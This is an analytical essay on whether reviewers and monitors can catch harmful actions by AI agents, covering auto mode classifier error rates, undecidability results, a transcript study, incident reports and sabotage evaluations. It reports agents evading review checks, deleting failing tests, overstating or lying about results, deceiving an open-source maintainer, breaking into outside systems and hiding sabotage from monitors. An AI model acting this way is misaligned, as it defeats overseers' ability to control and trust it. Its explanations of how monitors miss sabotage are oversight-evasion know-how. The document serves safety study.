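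After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and asks the user to approve actions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so few sessions should reach that limit from false alarms alone. At the 31.9% rate in Ji and colleagues' test, 20 false blocks would take about 63 harmless actions. The user might read a rare prompt like this more carefully than the fiftieth routine one, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

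The number of blocks is a poor guide to whether the check is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. If a typical session there had 26 actions that the classifier checked, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce that figure even if the agent never did anything wrong.

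False alarms are a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether an agent is misbehaving on purpose. When 2% of alarms are real, an investigator would have to examine about 50 blocked actions to find a harmful one, which might well be an honest mistake.

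## Must a harmful action look different from a harmless one?

A better rule can reduce a reviewer's errors only if harmful and harmless actions differ in some way that the reviewer can see. Ray (2026) states this limit mathematically in *What Can Be Enforced?* for checks that run before an agent acts. For a single decision based on fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false alarm rate, and combining rules that use the same information cannot lower it. If harmful and harmless actions look exactly alike, a reviewer who blocks 30% of the harmful ones will also block 30% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a block is no evidence of harm.

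How close real cases come to this depends on the kind of harm and on what the reviewer can see besides the action's text.

### Ordinary actions in the wrong circumstances

Computer viruses raised the same problem. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, pointed out that viruses rely on system services that have legitimate uses. He defined a virus as a program that modifies another program to include a version of itself. He noted that, by this definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) is a virus whenever it compiles a new version of itself.

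Whether a coding agent's action is harmful often depends on where it sends data and what the user authorised. Anthropic describes two cases from its own use of Claude Code in which auto mode blocked Claude's action. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. Publishing a report or taking an administrator role can be harmless, but these actions were dangerous because the report was meant for an internal drive and the user had asked for much less access.

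The origin of the data can matter too. *Environment Steering* (2026) discusses a test in which a user tells an agent to upload a file to GitHub, but the file contains an access key. The user authorised the upload but presumably didn't mean to publish the key. In another test, the agent has to reorder a T-shirt the user bought before. A valid product number can belong to the wrong shirt, so the proposed rule requires the number to come from the matching entry in the order history.

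People sometimes disagree about whether an effect is harmful. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans notes that a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or a nuisance the user knowingly accepts. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also treat danger as partly subjective, because a program that harms one person may seem safe to someone it doesn't harm.

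As these examples show, the text of an action often isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. The harm may still be detectable, because a reviewer can often look up the destination, the request and the source of the data. The user's wishes are harder to check if the user never stated them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the check may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous. Ji and colleagues also found many of its errors in such cases.

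### Deliberate flaws and deliberately poor work

Context helps less when the harm lies in the quality of the work. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a small change that makes a compiler mistranslate certain programs. The code would be the same whether or not the change was deliberate, but he said people would call it a bug if it were an accident and should call it a Trojan horse because it was deliberate.

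If a deliberate flaw is identical to a common mistake, reviewers are no more likely to find it than they are to find the mistake. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers often missed common mistakes.

Deliberately poor work may contain no single flaw worth reporting. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic considered what would happen if the model quietly did bad work on AI safety research. It might write slow or faulty code, spend too long on experiments, pursue unpromising ideas or give wrong answers to small questions, all of which also happen when a model is doing its best.

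The harm this can do unnoticed is limited. Anthropic argues that to have a catastrophic effect, the model would have to underperform very often, but not do so much worse than in other areas that people would investigate. Any evidence would therefore be in the pattern across many tasks. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect such a pattern, because research areas differ a lot in difficulty and in the tools they use.

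Anthropic expected that a model that regularly underperformed on purpose would discuss this in its reasoning text often enough for someone to notice. But when the opportunity is obvious, the model may not need to reason about it, which would leave nothing for a monitor to find. Anthropic therefore considered monitoring a weak safeguard against this and relied mainly on evidence that the model was unlikely to try it. It also thought that selectively poor work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment, since people still took part in all the critical work.

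### Why clean source code is not enough

Thompson's lecture also describes a compiler he had altered so that it could insert a backdoor into the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, so he made the compiler reproduce it whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then restore the original source code. A reviewer could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong, although the running programs were compromised.

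Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. His example was a compiler, but he thought other tools that handle programs would have worked too, and that tampering would be harder to detect the closer it was to the hardware. A diff has the same limitation, because it shows the source code an agent changed, but what runs also depends on the compiler, the build tools and the packages. In the xz case, part of the harmful code was missing from the public repository.

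Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. This doesn't help much when an agent wrote it and the reviewer is trying to find out whether to trust that agent.

The lecture shows that reading source code can't establish trust by itself, but it doesn't show that other methods fail. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had tried the attack on colleagues. One of them noticed that the compiled file grew by one byte each time the compiler compiled itself. While investigating, they rebuilt the compiler in a way that happened to remove the alteration. The clue was an unintended side effect, like the slow logins that exposed xz, and a reviewer can't count on an attacker making such mistakes.

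### What Rice's theorem does and does not show

Some arguments that reviewers can't reliably recognise harm rest on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

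To explain why, Evans takes any program, confines it so that it can't do harm itself, and adds a harmful step at the end. The combined program does harm only if the original program finishes. A perfect detector of harm could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the same construction to argue that no procedure can decide in general whether a program will harm people.

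*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The forbidden operation is visible in the code, but no one knows whether the program will ever reach it.

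Franco and Gershenson extend the result to agents that run programs as tools. No algorithm can correctly predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it can take impractically long in the worst case.

Detection can still work in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, not a correct answer about a particular one. Evans adds that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A reviewer can also refuse whatever it can't verify. Pérez-Acle cites the Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs, which admits only programs it can prove safe. It also rejects some safe programs, so the limit causes false alarms instead of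 misses.

Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises in programs not designed to cause it. He generated 2.2 million random programs in a simple language, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Running them for 32 steps cut this to 0.2%, and 128 steps missed none. These rates don't carry over to agents, because random programs are not much like an agent's code. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that took less time than running the program in full gave the wrong answer. The theoretical limit is therefore most relevant to an agent that knows how the check works and writes programs to defeat it.

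Rice's theorem is also weaker support than it seems for the claim that harmful actions can look harmless. The theorem is about predicting behaviour, and the behaviour of many shell commands is easy to predict. Even if we could predict with certainty that a command will delete a folder, we still wouldn't know whether the user wanted that.

### Effects that some harms require

Many kinds of harm require something observable to happen. However innocent the code looks, data can't leave a machine without a transfer, and files can't disappear unless something deletes or overwrites them. A reviewer can therefore watch for these effects instead of trying to recognise every program that might cause them. Evans sees no theoretical reason why detectors that observe behaviour could not be perfect, but he says the hard part is defining malicious behaviour without also blocking useful programs.

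Ray's results show that a check that runs before each action can perfectly enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, by keeping a running total and blocking any payment that would exceed the limit. It can also enforce a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws access. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires a judgement about whether the text contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong.

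If a kind of harm requires a certain effect, every harmful action of that kind has it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of harmless actions that also have it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one action in 10,000 leaks data and 2% of harmless actions send data somewhere. A reviewer who flagged every transfer would catch every leak, and the ratio would be 50, but only about 0.5% of the flags would be correct. Now suppose that every leak goes to an unfamiliar destination and only 0.1% of harmless actions send data to one. Flagging only transfers to unfamiliar destinations would raise the ratio to 1,000 and the share of correct flags to about 9%. If some leaks went to familiar destinations, however, this narrower rule would miss them.

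A transfer is also easier to confirm than a leak. Pérez-Acle proves that an observer watching a program can always confirm that it has broken a rule of the form "never do this". In his model of confidentiality, a program leaks if its published output depends on a secret. Confirming a leak can require comparing the program's complete output for different secrets, and an observer can't always tell whether an output is complete or more is still to come.

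The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of harm. The last column gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Kind of harm | Effect it requires | How distinctive the effect is |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving | A transfer to someone who should not have the data | Moderate: transfers are routine, but unfamiliar destinations are less common |
| Destruction | Deleting, overwriting or shutting down something of value | High if the scale is large or there is no copy; low for small deletions that resemble routine cleaning |
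| Lasting access | A way back in, such as a new key, account or scheduled job, or a flaw in the code | Fairly high for a new key or account; low for a flaw that could be a mistake |
| A weakened safeguard | A change to a setting, a permission or the code that enforces a rule | Fairly high if a check is switched off; low for a flaw that could be a mistake |
| Deliberately poor work | A worse result than the agent could have produced | Very low in any one task; possibly visible across many |

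Large-scale destruction is the easiest to recognise. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Few routine tasks have effects on that scale. Players of the approval game also missed obviously destructive commands least often.

The risk report partly supports the contrast between data leaving and poor work. Anthropic thought that a model trying to copy itself to an outside server would have to begin with a few "highly-suspicious actions", and it listed high odds of detection as a safeguard. A model that kept an unmonitored copy of itself running inside the company would have to keep working without giving itself away, yet Anthropic rated monitoring as weak there too. Even when a harmful action must produce some effect, the effect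 helps a reviewer only if someone is watching the place where it occurs and can tell it from normal activity.

The argument that harm need not look different is therefore strongest for deliberately poor work, where no single action has to stand out. It also applies when an agent creates lasting access or weakens safeguards through a code flaw that could pass for a mistake. It is weaker when the agent adds a key or switches off a check, because that leaves a specific change to find. When an agent sends data out or destroys something, the argument applies mainly to the wording of the command. A harmful transfer or deletion can have the same text as a harmless one, but it still sends or removes something, and a reviewer who knows where the data is going or what will be lost has a better chance of telling the two apart.

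## What traces have misbehaving agents left in real use?

An agent that does harm during real work usually leaves records, including the transcript, the changed files and logs of what it sent over the network. Researchers have searched large collections of transcripts for misbehaviour, and institutions have published accounts of particular incidents. Nobody told the agents in these cases to hide anything, unlike the agents in staged tests of whether models can hide harm. But this evidence covers only the cases that somebody noticed.

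### A search of 8,600 coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. Somewhat more than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The first kind, which the team calls monitor evasion, is when an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review or deleting a failing test. The second, overselling, is when an agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the transcript supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them.

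Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written rules. Another Claude model had drafted the rules from a short description and some annotated examples, and the team rewrote them by hand where necessary. The team then tried the rules on 100 random sessions, checked cases the judge had marked as severe, and revised them. It also compared the judge's verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts. Finally, a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the severe verdicts. It had to write the best case that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to uphold each verdict.

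The rules are strict about permission. An agent told to "commit this" may not skip a check that runs before each commit unless it asks whether to skip the check and the user says "yes". Telling the user afterwards does not excuse an unauthorised action. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant, as when the agent's reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

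| Behaviour | Public sessions, any case | Public sessions, severe | Transluce's sessions, any case | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one of Transluce's milder examples, the agent used an option that skips automatic checks, although no check had failed and a person still had to review the pull request. In a severe example, the agent turned off the rule requiring an approving review, merged its own change and turned the rule back on.

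The 1.9% amounts to about 95 sessions, 41 of them from one user, possibly because that user's instructions contained detailed review rules for the agents to break. Without those 41, the rate would be about 1.1%. But many sessions had no checks for the agent to weaken, so the rate among sessions with checks must be higher than 1.9%.

It isn't clear why Transluce's own sessions had so much less misbehavior. Fewer formal checks could explain a low rate of monitor evasion but not of overselling, since an agent can make a false claim in any session. The tasks, instructions or models may have differed. The difference is a reason not to treat 2% as the rate for coding agents in general.

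The results also don't show which model behaves best. The judge found some overselling in 62.2% of Claude Haiku 4.5's public sessions and 17.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but those figures come from only 37 and 46 sessions, respectively. More importantly, people use different models for different tasks, so a model that gets harder work or stricter review rules has more chances to misbehave. The user with 41 severe cases may also have raised the figure for whichever model they used most. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks.

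The study helps estimate the base rate, which is otherwise mostly guesswork. If each session with severe monitor evasion contains one such action, and sessions average 100 actions (both figures are invented), then about one action in 5,000 would be severe evasion. If auto mode's published error rates held for such actions, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

### What gave the agents away in the transcripts

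Agents often explained in their reasoning why they were about to switch off a check, calling the change pragmatic or minor. In one session that Zhang presents, the agent had to convert a set of tests. It mentioned in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary it marked the conversion as complete. The deletion would still have appeared in the diff.

Sometimes the user was the first to notice the misbehavior. One agent was supposed to interview the user before planning some work, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and gave the user a summary. The user replied that they were confused because they hadn't been asked any questions.

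Such cases don't show that misbehaving agents usually leave plenty of evidence, because the study's rules would have excluded severe misbehaviour that left no clear trace in the transcript. A claim counted as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report from what it had seen, and the judge had to treat a case as not severe unless the transcript contained strong evidence.

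The team was also more worried about false alarms than misses and concentrated its checks on severe verdicts, so the checks provide less evidence about severe cases that the judge overlooked. Omissions were especially hard to catch because the judge had to read the whole transcript to establish that something was missing. For similar reasons, Transluce chose not to measure laziness.

Transluce attributes many of the severe cases of monitor evasion to overeagerness. The study does not show that the agents wanted to escape oversight for its own sake. Some users kept giving work to an agent that had bypassed review, so they may have found the shortcut convenient.

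### Damage to files

Overeager and mistaken agents also damage files, generally without trying to hide it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between 2024 and 2026. The reports covered 13 agent products, and most came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software problems. In 158 reports an agent had done confirmed damage, in 49 someone had demonstrated an attack, and the other 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

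In the 207 incidents and attacks the researchers studied, the most common harm was writing unwanted data (44%), such as generated data that replaced real content, followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of cases, the damage reached beyond the project folder. One agent destroyed 110 legal documents by copying only the empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleting the originals.

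The agents usually didn't alert users to the damage. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 21% recognised the damage and apologised. The researchers say the other 11% lied, for example by generating fake test results, though a user's report can't always show whether the agent knew its statement was false. One agent erased a file and immediately said that no problems had occurred.

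Users mostly found the damage. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had noticed, the user noticed immediately in 83% and later in 10%. The remaining 8% were attacks designed to be invisible, typically thefts of credentials through planted instructions. Users can take longer to notice deleted code than other lost files, especially if the deletion makes an error message disappear.

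Even when users noticed the damage at once, it was often too late. In 40% of cases, the user could not fully undo the damage. The effect was therefore a tell that people recognised, but a reviewer could not have used it to stop the action.

The 83% is also probably too high as an estimate for all such damage, because people can report only what they have noticed. A user who doesn't notice that a file was deleted, for example, will not open a GitHub issue about it.

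### A malicious change to a real project

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a more serious case, in which an agent tried to conceal what it was doing. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. To measure what the models could do, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs.

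In the worst incident, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which the agent was using to get round a restriction. This alert, which was unrelated to the code, exposed the incident. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some may have gone unnoticed for about three days. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran.

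People outside AISI were also suspicious of the agent's code. A maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who thought it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The agent was deceiving the people who had to review its code, so the maintainer's refusal is some evidence that reviewers can catch a disguised change. But this is only one case, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

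It is debatable how much this reveals about a model with aims of its own. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributes the behaviour to the set-up: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers have repeatedly taken routes their operators had not authorised.

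AISI's account gives some support to both. Some of the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but in other runs it overstepped even though it had what it needed. AISI also couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. The deception AISI describes was aimed at outsiders who stood in the way of the task, so the incident is weak evidence about what an agent would leave in its transcript if it wanted to deceive the people who keep that transcript.

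### Incidents that surfaced months later

Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations only when it searched the records of its own tests. It began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, all during tests that should have had no internet access. The earliest activity dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

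In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from the July search.

That search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had overlooked a set of runs. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

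Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents. David Rein of METR said in October 2026 that recent incidents had left ample evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. But evidence can go unread for months. OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had done something other than answer the questions in a cybersecurity test, according to a *Washington Post* report listed in the AI Incident Database.

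It can be hard to tell from the records why an agent acted as it did. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written in its reasoning text. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on that text.

Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing.

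The same reasoning would have misled one of the company's automated monitors, which read it and accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. A retrospective test showed that the auto mode classifier, which doesn't see the agent's commentary, would have blocked two of the three incidents found in July.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and working around limits on its access to data and web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

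One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in the form to say it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them, and they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

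Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, which includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. The record had existed all along, and the website had flagged it as spam, but a spam label on a tip form gives nobody a reason to suspect an AI agent.

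The main incidents compare as follows:

| Incident | When it happened | What brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code sent to a real project (AISI) | 25–28 July | An alert about data leaving a test machine | Up to about three days |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | A search prompted by another company's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
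| A further break-in (Anthropic) | January | Gathering transcripts for an outside investigator | About seven months |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic's notice to the police | 81 days until the police knew |

Live monitoring of the effects of an agent's actions detected misbehavior by far the fastest. No incident was discovered because a reviewer stopped a suspicious command, but that isn't evidence that such reviews fail. The cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that normally protect users, so often no reviewer could have stopped a command.

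### Why the missed cases are hard to count

The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so it undercounts misbehavior. It will also overrepresent cases with obvious traces, because those are easier to notice, and this will make misbehaving agents look more careless than they are.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions, of which 100 leave obvious traces and 900 leave faint ones. Reviewers notice 90 of the obvious cases and nine of the faint ones. The public record would then contain 99 cases, 91% of them with obvious traces, although only 10% of all the harmful actions left such traces. Conclusions that are accurate for those 99 cases could be badly wrong for the other 901.

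This problem affects some sources more than others. The file reports depend on a user noticing the damage and deciding to write about it. Transluce's judge read transcripts whether or not anyone had complained, so it could find cases the user had overlooked, but only if the transcript contained the evidence. Anthropic's wider search was stronger for finding break-ins to outside systems, because every break-in requires a connection to the system, but it would be much less useful for finding a subtle flaw in code.

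Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two surveys, and in principle the same method could work here. If one search finds 30 incidents, a second finds 20, and 15 appear in both, then the second search found half of the incidents that the first had found. If it found half of all incidents, there are about 40 in total, and both searches missed about five. For Anthropic's break-ins, the July search found three incidents, and the later one found those three and one more. The method gives a total of four, which suggests that none are missing.

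The numbers are far too small for that to be reassuring, and the method assumes that the two searches are independent. Anthropic's searches were not independent, because both looked for signs of internet access and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider one. The assumption is least likely to hold when an agent keeps harm out of the records. Both searches would tend to miss such cases, so the estimated total would barely change however many there were.

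## Can models hide harmful actions when told to try?

Most of the agents in these incidents weren't trying to hide anything from the people who kept their records, so the incidents are weak evidence about what a model could hide if it tried. Sabotage evaluations test this more directly, because researchers give a model a harmful goal and tell it not to get caught.

These tests measure whether a model can hide harmful actions, not how likely it is to do so. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill, because it may have refused to take part. Anthropic publishes results for its Claude models in the system cards it releases with new models and in separate risk reports.

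### How a sabotage evaluation is scored

In SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's main test, Anthropic tells the agent to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious. A hypothetical pair would be repairing a company's billing software and sending its customer list to an outsider. A second AI model reviews the record of the run and scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour looks. The run counts as unnoticed sabotage if the agent completes the harmful task and the score stays below a set threshold.

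The headline rate therefore combines two probabilities:

unnoticed sabotage rate = P(completes the harmful task) × P(unnoticed | completes it)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, gives enough detail to separate how often the agent completes a harmful task from how often the reviewer misses it. When the reviewer could read the agent's reasoning text, Opus 4.8 completed the harmful task in 20% of runs and did so unnoticed in 1.3%. In 1,000 runs, the reviewer would miss 13 of 200 completed harmful tasks, a miss rate of 6.5%, which is five times the headline rate of 1.3%.

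The headline rate can also be low because the model refuses the harmful task, which lowers the rate as much as getting caught does. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 attempted the task in about 33% of runs, while the older Opus 4.6 attempted it in about 90%. The rate also doesn't account for false alarms. A reviewer that flagged every run would keep the rate at zero but would be useless in practice.

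### Rates for successive Claude models

Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), part of Anthropic's case was that the model couldn't reliably hide its actions on complex tasks, even when prompted to.

That claim was harder to make by February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test in which the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model. Anthropic set up the reviewer to resemble a monitor it had previously used on its own coding sessions. Opus 4.6 completed the harmful task unnoticed in 18% of runs when the reviewer could read its reasoning, significantly more often than earlier models. It mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for its predecessor,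 Opus 4.5. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a planning space that the reviewer couldn't see, it succeeded in 46% of runs.

With reasoning switched off, though, Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 16% of runs, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the risk of successful sabotage had not increased, because Opus 4.6 had not improved on Opus 4.5's best result, which came without reasoning. That conclusion is open to question, because Opus 4.6 reasons on most requests at its default settings, and with reasoning on it was better at hiding than Opus 4.5.

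The May card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, report much lower rates of unnoticed sabotage:

| Model | Date of card | Reviewer reads the reasoning | Agent plans in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | Near zero | Comparable to Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Just over 1% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Near zero | In line with earlier Sonnet models |

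Only comparisons within one card are reliable. Opus 4.6 went from 18% to near zero although the model was the same, so the test, or the way Anthropic ran it, must have changed. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a decline in ability. In the May results, Opus 4.6 also mentioned the harmful task in about 99% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, rather than 26%, although Anthropic may have counted mentions differently.

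Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, was also the best at hiding harmful actions among the models in the May card. It mentioned the harmful task in only about 21% of runs, and when it could plan in private, it succeeded somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. It also did much better than Opus 4.8 on a second test, set in high-stakes software environments, where Opus 4.8 succeeded in roughly 5% of runs when the reviewer couldn't read its reasoning. In June, Sonnet 5 scored zero on a version of this second test because the reviewers flagged every harmful task it completed.

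A reviewer that does well on average may still be poor at catching one particular kind of harm. Anthropic ran each of SHADE-Arena's 24 tasks 75 times, so Opus 4.8's success rate of just over 1% amounts to about 20 successes in 1,800 runs. The large majority of those successes came from a single task. If that task accounted for 15 of the 20 (a hypothetical figure), the model would have succeeded in 20% of its runs there and in about 0.3% of the others.

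To check whether its prompts had failed to bring out Opus 4.8's full ability, Anthropic also trained a copy of the model specifically for this kind of task. The copy completed the harmful task in 52% of runs, compared with 20% for the original, but the rate of unnoticed sabotage rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewer caught about 94% of completed harmful tasks before the training and 95% after. The training seems to have made the model more likely to do harm but not much better at hiding it.

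Two simpler tests also found limits in skills that models would need to hide harmful actions. A model that misbehaved very rarely might not do so during testing, so Anthropic asked models to take a particular harmless action about 1% of the time. Without help in choosing when to act, Opus 4.8 never took the action in 4,000 samples. Anthropic also gave models a secret password and had an AI investigator try to extract it in 50 conversations per model. No model was particularly good at keeping the secret over a long conversation, and Opus 4.8 was worse than most. Neither test involves real harm, but a model that can't keep a password secret would probably struggle to hide a hostile aim for months.

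### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. It argued that a model with a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught" if it had no more skill at hiding that goal than Opus 4.6 had shown in the test.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for a model that pursues a goal persistently than for one that waits for a single good opportunity. Suppose, to simplify, that the reviewer catches every failed attempt. A model with an 18% chance of success each time would have less than a 1% chance of getting away with three acts of sabotage in a row. If it needed only one act, its chance would be 18%, which is not remote.

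Anthropic acknowledged that the test was not strong evidence. It had no human results for comparison, and it used fairly light prompting and no training to improve the model's performance. The AI reviewer also saw everything the agent did, which isn't always true in real use. The low rating therefore also rested on Anthropic's security measures and on evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals to hide.

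METR, an outside evaluation group, had access to an unredacted version of the risk report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak. The rating can still hold without those claims, but it then depends more heavily on the others. METR also carried out a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

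In June, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as very low. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. But the company then raised its risk estimate in a new report. Anthropic published that report on 14 August, and it covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

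Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, explains that Anthropic now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic thus attributed the change to real incidents rather than to a worse score on a sabotage evaluation.

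Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that this model was among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic also monitored how the model behaved in the company's own use. The model sometimes worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and in each the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception.

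However, the two findings are related. The better a model is at avoiding detection, the less we can conclude when monitoring finds nothing. Finding no deliberate sabotage is strong evidence that there was none if the monitor would detect 95% of cases, but much weaker evidence if it would detect only half.

### An audit of models trained to sabotage openly

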